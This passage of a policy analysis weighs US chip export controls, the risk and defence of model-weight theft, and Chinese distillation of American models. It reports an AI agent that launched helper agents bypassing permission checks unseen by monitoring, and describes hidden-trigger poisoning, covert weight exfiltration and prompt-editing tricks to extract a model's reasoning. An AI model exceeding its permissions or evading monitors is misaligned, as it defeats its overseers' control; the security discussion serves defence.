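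Epoch AI also tentatively suggests that the lag has been fairly steady because the gap in compute has not changed much either. The evidence is thin, since the best models are not always those with the most training compute and Epoch AI lacks good data on developers' total computing budgets. It thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production quickly, and that the American boom in data centres could widen it. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap "may" be widening.

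This analysis supports the claim that compute matters. The case for the controls also requires showing that they cause the shortage of compute, which comparisons of spending cannot establish.

### What economists have measured

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of the missing comparison by finding firms that a restriction affected and similar firms that it did not. They then compare how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Several teams have applied this method to American export controls, and their results seem to conflict.

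The closest match to a restriction on chips is a 2007 American rule limiting exports of goods that the Chinese military could use. The US government had planned to restrict 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent, and other foreign suppliers did not replace them. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted goods.

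*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found the opposite effect for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it, from a sample of about 28,000. Being put on the list reduced the number and quality of the firms' patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

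That detail may reconcile the two findings. A firm that loses a foreign component can assign its engineers to develop a replacement, but losing its American research partners leaves it with fewer people to do that work. Chip controls take away a component but allow most scientific contact to continue, so in this respect they are more like the 2007 rule. However, a Chinese AI developer cannot replace an Nvidia chip by doing more research of its own, and the experiments that might make its models more efficient also need chips.

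More research also does not mean that a firm is better off. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. Listing did not significantly affect their solvency, so the typical firm shrank but survived. Other studies reviewed in the paper found that listed firms increased their research spending and patenting. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They could not see whether listed firms had moved business to new, related companies, which would make the losses look larger than they were.

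*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, uses monthly trade data up to August 2024. It finds that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The equipment result is more informative because the trade categories are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary ones, so exports of the chips that matter for AI may have fallen by much more than 21 percent. The rise in equipment sales shows that China stocked its factories before other governments tightened their own rules.

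In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers made their own copies of projects related to language models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to compressing models and running them efficiently.

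Jin and colleagues say these changes are consistent with an effect of the controls, but do not claim to have proved one. Chinese developers had other reasons to adopt open models in these years, including the arrival of good ones. The results fit the view that the controls pushed Chinese work towards efficiency, but they do not show whether any gain in efficiency made up for the missing chips.

None of these studies measures how the controls affected the quality of Chinese models. The controls since 2022 apply to every company in China, so there is no exempt group of Chinese AI developers to compare against. American developers are a poor comparison group because their spending rose sharply at the same time.

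### Training

In July 2025, AI Frontiers judged that hardware limits had "not really" held back the capability of Chinese models, based on benchmarks that showed American and Chinese models fairly evenly matched. Private and harder tests have since shown wider gaps, so it probably overrated Chinese models. But it was right that the controls had not stopped Chinese developers from competing.

Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to get round the controls, which is the best reason to think the controls have delayed them by some months. Companies would not have paid smugglers or rented data centres in Malaysia if domestic chips had been good enough for training. If foreign chips were decisive for Kimi K3, the model would have been later or weaker without them. A delay of a few months is plausible on this evidence, but a precise figure would depend on how much Chinese companies would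 have spent if they could have bought chips freely, which is unknown.

Anthropic's forecast is much higher. It argues that it "may be possible to lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The forecast depends on a future policy that would tighten the controls and also stop distillation, so it does not measure what the present controls have achieved. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

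At the rates of progress used earlier, the lag formula converts the 11-fold gap in compute that Anthropic cites for tighter rules into a lead of 11 months, slightly below the bottom of Anthropic's range. A lead of 24 months would require a gap of about 190-fold, unless the leader also pulled ahead in methods. Anthropic expects that to happen as AI systems take over more of AI research. The upper half of its range therefore depends much more on faster automated research in the United States than on chips alone.

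### Deployment

Chinese companies have struggled more visibly to serve their users. DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users after R1 became famous. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is far more likely. Moonshot and Zhipu limited new customers in 2026 because they lacked computing capacity. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by making AI scarcer or more expensive.

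IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s, a modest number by American standards, would in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. Chip supply can therefore determine whether a company turns customers away or operates on a global scale.

Rationing does not by itself prove that export controls are to blame, because American companies also run short of chips. In early 2025 OpenAI limited use of GPT-4.5 because it did not have enough. Media reports that year also suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle. According to AI Frontiers, state-owned companies probably bought many of them for political reasons and managed their data centres badly. If the reports are right, China could have served more users with the chips it already had.

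However, idle chips in a badly run provincial data centre are of little use to Moonshot, and demand has grown since 2025. The evidence that a shortage limits what leading Chinese developers can offer customers is stronger than the evidence that it limits the quality of their models. A shortage is likely to affect customers first, because a developer can concentrate its chips on one training run and leave customers waiting.

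### The pace of releases

The newest evidence on how often Chinese developers can release major models comes from a Reuters story published on 26 November 2026, a week after the American rule on rented chips took effect (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November but had not done so. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

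The delay to GLM-5.5 is so far weak evidence about the effect of chip controls. The model was already behind schedule when the new rule was only a week old, and one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation. The same source said the chip rule could now push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said a new design let it match much larger models.

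Moonshot's warning is more directly about chips, but it describes a worst case, because the rule still allows smaller rentals and BIS can license larger ones. All of the information comes from anonymous people familiar with the companies, who may have reasons to exaggerate. A developer might stress the harm to persuade Washington to grant licences, or blame the Americans for a delay that has other causes. But The Business Times also reports that some data-centre owners in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests that they expect a real change.

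A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last. Because the lag grows between releases, the average lag is three months longer than the release-day lag if releases come every six months, and six months longer if they come every 12. Going from six to 12 months would put Moonshot a further three months behind on average, before counting any loss of quality from having fewer chips.

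Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On its previous schedule, the successor would follow around January 2027, but KIberblick puts the release in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas chips. China's overall lag would grow by less than Moonshot's if other Chinese developers released strong models in between. How much China's lag grows will therefore depend on whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax relied on rented chips as heavily as Moonshot did.

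## How likely weight theft is, and what protection costs

A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips has more to gain from stealing a finished model. The earlier calculations assumed a 30 percent chance that a thief would get a given American model. That figure cannot be checked against past thefts, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. Any estimate has to rest on related incidents, China's motives and what developers say about their defences.

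### What thieves have taken so far

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involved technical documents, not weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal cloud account while he had ties to Chinese technology companies. He pasted material into a note-taking program and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Google discovered the uploads months after the last one.

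Outsiders have also used a model without permission. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could query the model but did not get its weights.

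In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. Lohn notes that the code included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the product. Rivals can learn from such a leak how a product works and how its developer defends it, but they do not get the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions other kinds of security breach at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Nobody in these cases is known to have got past the extra controls around a model's weights, and some probably never tried. But employees and contractors can provide a way in, and a spy who starts with internal messages or a staff account may be able to gain further access.

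### Why the lack of public cases proves little

A theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and tells someone. Developers do not notice everything that happens on their own machines. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes an AI agent that an Anthropic employee had set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring missed all of them. Anthropic found out only because one helper deleted a large number of jobs, which a careful thief would avoid doing.

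Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about thefts. Brundage points out that a hacked company may suffer no financial or reputational harm if the public never hears of the hack. California requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Intelligence agencies that learn of a theft may hide what they know to protect their sources.

Suppose American developers have trained 20 models worth stealing, and a thief had an independent 30 percent chance of stealing each one. The table gives the chance that the public would still not have heard of any theft.

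| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of no public case among 20 models |
|---|---|
| All | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Half | 4 percent |
| A quarter | 21 percent |
| A tenth | 54 percent |

If every theft became public, the absence of any known theft would rule out a 30 percent chance of theft. But if only a tenth of thefts became public, there could be a 30 percent chance of theft and it would still be slightly more likely than not that none would be known.

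The quality of Chinese models is better evidence. Companies that regularly received American weights soon after training could probably release products that trail the frontier by less than the current four to eight months. In the summary of a joint advisory published in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, but do not mention stolen weights. It therefore seems unlikely that weights are often stolen for the benefit of Chinese companies. This evidence would not reveal an intelligence service that stole one model and used it in secret.

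### Why China has more reason to steal

Lohn thinks that until recently China had limited motives to steal American AI, because it didn't need the best model to pursue its aim of reaching many users. China also had reasons to distrust a foreign model. Such a model can reflect its designers' political views, and researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

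Lohn thinks AI models' hacking ability is changing this calculation. In 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW topped a ranking of people and programs that find software flaws for rewards. Mythos came later, and China could test it only by stealing it. Developers of such models also hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. A thief could use such a list without running the model, so chip controls would not limit that damage.

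The motive to steal a particular model weakens as Chinese developers catch up with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, so a thief would gain much less from stealing Mythos 5 now than in the summer. The newest unreleased models have become more attractive targets.

Other restrictions may instead make theft more likely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make distillation harder, because each legitimate or semi-legitimate way to access a model becomes more difficult.

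### Which attackers developers say they can stop

Anthropic first applied its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report says that the security measures should stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop those attackers yet.

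Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). This puts the company's aim somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, because SL3 covers disloyal employees, including skilled ones.

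The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some other developers had committed to protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders, while others had made no public commitment about security. The companies' security commitments are their own descriptions of their aims, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic, for example, removed its caveats about six of its ten main controls from the public version of its report.

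### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to let fewer people and programs access the weights. Most researchers need to run a model or train it further, and software can let them do so without giving them the file. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, and makes privileged users of its cloud systems log in again every hour. It has also planned to use fake weights, which only an intruder would have reason to open.

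Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the building. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the two-terabyte model described earlier, with and without compressing it.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file | File compressed to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |

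A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice. If monitors have a 2 percent chance of spotting the theft on any day, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 2 percent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs 12 days has about a 78 percent chance. Limits on outgoing data therefore work well only with good monitoring, and compression helps the thief a great deal by shortening the transfer. Even if a 185-day transfer went undetected, the model would be half a year old by the time it finished.

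A developer with many customers cannot set the limit on outgoing data very low, because it has to send out the model's answers too. If 10,000 chips each produce 1,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up four bytes, the answers amount to 40 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take 14 hours. A thief who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in what looked like ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the answers came from the model, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. An unreleased model used only by the developer's own staff sends out much less text, so the developer can set a much lower limit.

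Protected hardware guards against someone who has taken over the computer that controls the AI chips. Ordinarily that computer can read the weights in the chips' memory. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip, and the computer cannot read them from the chip's memory. Current products do not fully achieve this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

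### The time and money needed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare indication of what a large security effort costs a developer. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on this, they did about 37 years of work in total, not all of it on weight security. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford that, though the delayed products may have cost it more than the salaries.

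Reaching SL5, the highest security level, would take years. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The task force is planning for attacks by an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

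The group's draft standard would put model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each in a single building and running only approved code. Anyone moving out more data than an enclave's limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Developers that now train one model across several distant data centres might have to stop doing so, or exchange updates by courier once a day. Staff with the most sensitive access would go through interviews and continuous monitoring, and work in pairs.

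The draft doesn't estimate the total cost of these protections. Some of the work has to start long before it is needed, because chipmakers take years to add security features and finished buildings are hard to convert. Private vetting may not be good enough without the government's help, and even double encryption may not protect a long-distance link from a leading state.

Isolation would suit models used internally better than models that serve customers. The standard is meant mainly for developers close to automating AI research. These developers would earn more from running their best model internally than from selling access to it, so they could keep it on an isolated network without losing customers.

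Security experts disagree more about what to pay for first than about what would help. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank security priorities. The leaders ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as most important, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. But the six priorities they considered most cost-effective were mainly guidance, planning and information sharing. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a security company that could profit from some of the recommendations.

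### Whether protection is worth its cost

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that AI cannot be protected from leading states, or that protecting it would slow research too much. He takes their case seriously. Attackers can choose among many ways in and need to succeed only once. The Stuxnet program, which reportedly cost about $1 billion, sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz. AI developers rely on software and hardware from many suppliers, change their systems constantly and employ many foreigners who could not get a security clearance.

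AI may also be making attacks easier. Layered defence works as long as the attacker fails to find a hole in at least one layer. Lohn argues that it works less well against AI that never stops probing. He describes a Chinese attacker who used about twenty AI models together to attack real targets with familiar techniques. Defenders can use AI to look for the same holes, and he thinks it is unclear which side gains more.

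Brundage nevertheless thinks that weights are a good target for protection. The file is large, few people need to handle it directly, and it can stay inside a few data centres while queries and answers pass through channels that the developer controls. He thinks algorithmic secrets are different because an employee can remember them and pass them on in a sentence. He cites nuclear weapons and the cryptographic keys that protect internet traffic as evidence that security can succeed, noting that the keys stay safe although billions of people depend on them.

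The keys are the better comparison because people use them all the time, but they are tiny and can stay in a few special devices, while a popular model's weights have to sit in the memory of thousands of chips. Brundage concedes that confidential computing was not yet ready for models of that size when he wrote in early 2025, and he wants governments to help pay for it. He hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it, but does not promise to make theft impossible.

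Chip controls make that standard harder to meet. A rival with plenty of chips will give up on theft once it costs more than training its own model, but a rival that cannot get the chips lacks that option and may be willing to pay for an operation on the scale of Stuxnet.

Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is slower research. His example is a measure that slows a company by half, which no company would accept on its own. Whether a country should accept a slowdown depends on its chip policy. In the earlier model, perfect security increases the expected lag by 11 months times the probability of theft if chip controls are in place, but by only 2 months times that probability if they are not. Each 10 percent slowdown across all American developers for a year would reduce the lead by about 1.2 months.

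| Chance of theft without strong security | Largest slowdown worth accepting, with chip controls | Without chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 2 percent |
| 30 percent | 28 percent | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 55 percent | 10 percent |

Real security would be imperfect, so the true limits are lower, but the doomers' objection is much weaker with chip controls than without them.

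If only one developer slows down, the United States keeps its lead, but that developer loses ground to its American competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down for safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers might take the lead. Rules that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of this problem, as would public funding for tools they could all use.

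### What this implies for the chance of theft

The chance of theft is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A figure of 30 percent could mean that China tries to steal every important model and usually fails, or that it tries four times in ten and succeeds in three quarters of its attempts. No developer claims it can stop a leading state's best operation, so the second seems closer to the truth. The chance of theft then depends mostly on how badly China wants a particular model, which outsiders can only guess. For one frontier model, any estimate from 10 to 60 percent seems defensible. Criminal groups are more numerous, but current defences are designed to stop them, so each group's chance of stealing a model is probably much lower.

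Partial security can lower both the chance that each attempt succeeds and the number of attempts, by making them so expensive that even a state has to choose its targets. In the earlier example, stealing every new model cut China's lag from 12 months to two. If better security allows only one successful theft a year, the lag starts at two months after each theft and climbs back to 12, averaging nearly eight. American developers would still lose a model every year, but chip controls would keep more than half of their effect.

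## Distillation as a way round both restrictions

A Chinese developer may not need to steal a model that it can pay to use, because it can train its own model on that model's answers. There is much better evidence for distillation than for weight theft, because American developers can count the requests they receive.

### How one model learns from another's answers

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student has usually already learned language and general knowledge from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Its developer then takes four steps:

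1. Write or collect tasks, such as programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its written reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. Throw away bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

The last step works like any other training. For each token in a saved answer, the computer calculates a penalty and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it:

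penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 20 percent, the penalty is 1.6. At 80 percent, it is 0.2. Calculating the penalty requires the teacher's text but not its weights, and the amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't affect the result.

The copying itself takes little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, according to Epoch AI. Training a student with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, at six operations per weight per token, and 100 H100s could complete it in a little over five hours. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took about 5,000 times as many operations. Even a student with a trillion weights could learn from 100 billion tokens in about 23 days on 750 H100s, just under the threshold in the November 2026 rule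 on rented chips.

The teacher also runs on its owner's hardware, so a Chinese company that buys answers from Claude is in effect using American chips that the export controls are supposed to keep from it. Chips still matter for the student's original training. If that training used 17 trillion tokens, it took over 4,000 times as much compute as distilling on 4 billion tokens.

### What American companies have counted

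OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account, describing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported much higher numbers and accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

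| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
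| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other details of the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these attributions, and Anthropic gains commercially if the US government acts against its rivals.

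The number of exchanges is also an imperfect measure of training data. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of theirs to serve customers, who thought they were talking to Kimi or DeepSeek but received Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, then saved at least some of the answers for training. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at the time might have been measuring Claude instead. Testing the downloaded weights would avoid this mistake.

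Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, the 150,000 reported in February came to just over a billion tokens, less than needed to distil R1. The 12.1 million exchanges from two weeks in July would come to about 93 billion. Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek distilled Claude on a large scale therefore dates mainly from the summer.

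### The US government's accusation and China's reply

The White House adopted the companies' complaint in April 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The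 advisory also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure, which covered only one run, leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press). The commerce ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times).

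The commerce ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic says so too, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But the ministry's reply does not address the practice in dispute, which is using false accounts to distil somebody else's model against the owner's terms.

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. This evidence, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), does not depend on American accusations.

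In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on a set of 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to teams short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

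These projects show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, regard training on the outputs of American models as normal work. The projects were small and openly published, so they do not confirm the vast covert campaigns that Anthropic describes. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

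### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more compute-efficient, but the evidence for this is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in original training compute was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. This difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the general gain. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

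A several-fold gain would still shorten the lag considerably. By the lag formula used earlier, a tenfold gap in compute causes a lag of about 10.5 months. If distillation had the same effect as tripling compute, the lag would fall to five and a half months, and if it had the same effect as a fivefold increase, to about three. A gain of roughly two to four times would be enough to explain why Chinese models trail by only four to eight months. Other advantages could also explain this, so the calculation shows only that distillation could be a sufficient explanation.

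### What the student does not learn

A smaller student model learns less. Epoch AI gives these results for R1 and the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Each size is the number of weights the model uses per token.

| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
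| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test. But it scores less than half as high as the teacher on the science test, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Someone who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate what the student had learned.

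The size of the student model is less of an obstacle for the leading Chinese developers, because their flagship models are very large. But building and running a large student takes many chips, so chip controls still limit how much a Chinese developer can gain by distilling a good teacher.

Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers targeted but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which often struggle with tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

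Anthropic thinks the gains spread further. It says a model that learns to reason from a frontier teacher can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even if the saved answers contain little about either, but it gives no figures. This finding is compatible with Epoch AI's caution, since a model can improve at many things without matching its teacher at all of them.

Imitation alone is also unlikely to produce a first-rate reasoning model, because that usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, as the researcher Nathan Lambert points out in a comment cited by Epoch AI. The student model's developer has to run this training on its own chips. The teacher model can do some of the other work. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, according to Anthropic, and other developers have used Claude to write practice tasks. Anthropic argues that chip controls therefore limit distillation too. They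 do limit building the student and running its reinforcement learning, but they limit copying the teacher's answers much less, because that needs few chips.

### Whether distillation is why the gap narrowed

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

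The timing fits the official's view. The advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024, and the lag has shrunk since peaking at 14 months in May 2024. But DeepSeek's efficient designs and the first reasoning models date from the same period, and either could also have narrowed the lag. Distillation also depends on the developer's skills, since a company that can't already train a large model and run reinforcement learning on it would get much less from buying the same answers.

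The US government and the Chinese companies both have reasons to slant what they say about distillation, because if it explains most of China's progress, the chip controls look more successful and Chinese engineers less so. A better test would be to make distillation harder and see whether Chinese developers slow down.

### What happened when American developers tightened their safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect begun that test. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. It has built software that detects patterns of bulk extraction, and it asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. With Claude Fable 5.1 it introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new accounts that connect their own software to Claude from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make the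 model reveal its reasoning.

These measures have hindered some developers. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. In November, one of Reuters' sources said better safeguards were partly to blame for the late arrival of GLM-5.3's successor, GLM-5.5, The Business Times reported. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company too (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

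The reports suggest that both companies relied on distillation to a significant degree, because tighter safeguards would not have delayed a flagship model if distillation had been a minor convenience. The reports come from anonymous sources and do not include how many weeks of delay the safeguards caused. The new rule on rented chips also took effect in the same month, so either the rule or the safeguards could have caused later delays.

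Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai may help to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the safeguards. Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot's next releases are delayed much more than Z.ai's, the chip rule is the more likely cause. If both companies' releases are delayed by similar amounts, the safeguards probably explain more of the delay. The comparison would be rough, because Reuters' source expects the chip rule to delay Z.ai as well.

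Both companies also responded by looking for other models to distill. Zhipu's staff turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models. Protection at two developers therefore achieves little if a third sells a model that is nearly as good and has weaker safeguards. Companies can also distill published models, since anyone can run one and save its answers, though a model trained on those answers will usually start further behind the frontier.

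Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, doubts that Washington can stop the grey market in access to Claude. His *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that resellers serve students, programmers and hobbyists in China as well as AI companies, sometimes at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. They register accounts in bulk and fake identity documents. If a check requires a real person, agents recruit one in a poor country. The resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers, so distillation is partly a by-product of ordinary demand. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of a ban.

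He was writing in July, before the reports of delays. A reseller can get round an identity check, but the accounts it sells still show only summaries of the model's reasoning. Changing what the model reveals may therefore work better than controlling who uses it, at least until someone finds a way round that too.

### The law on distillation

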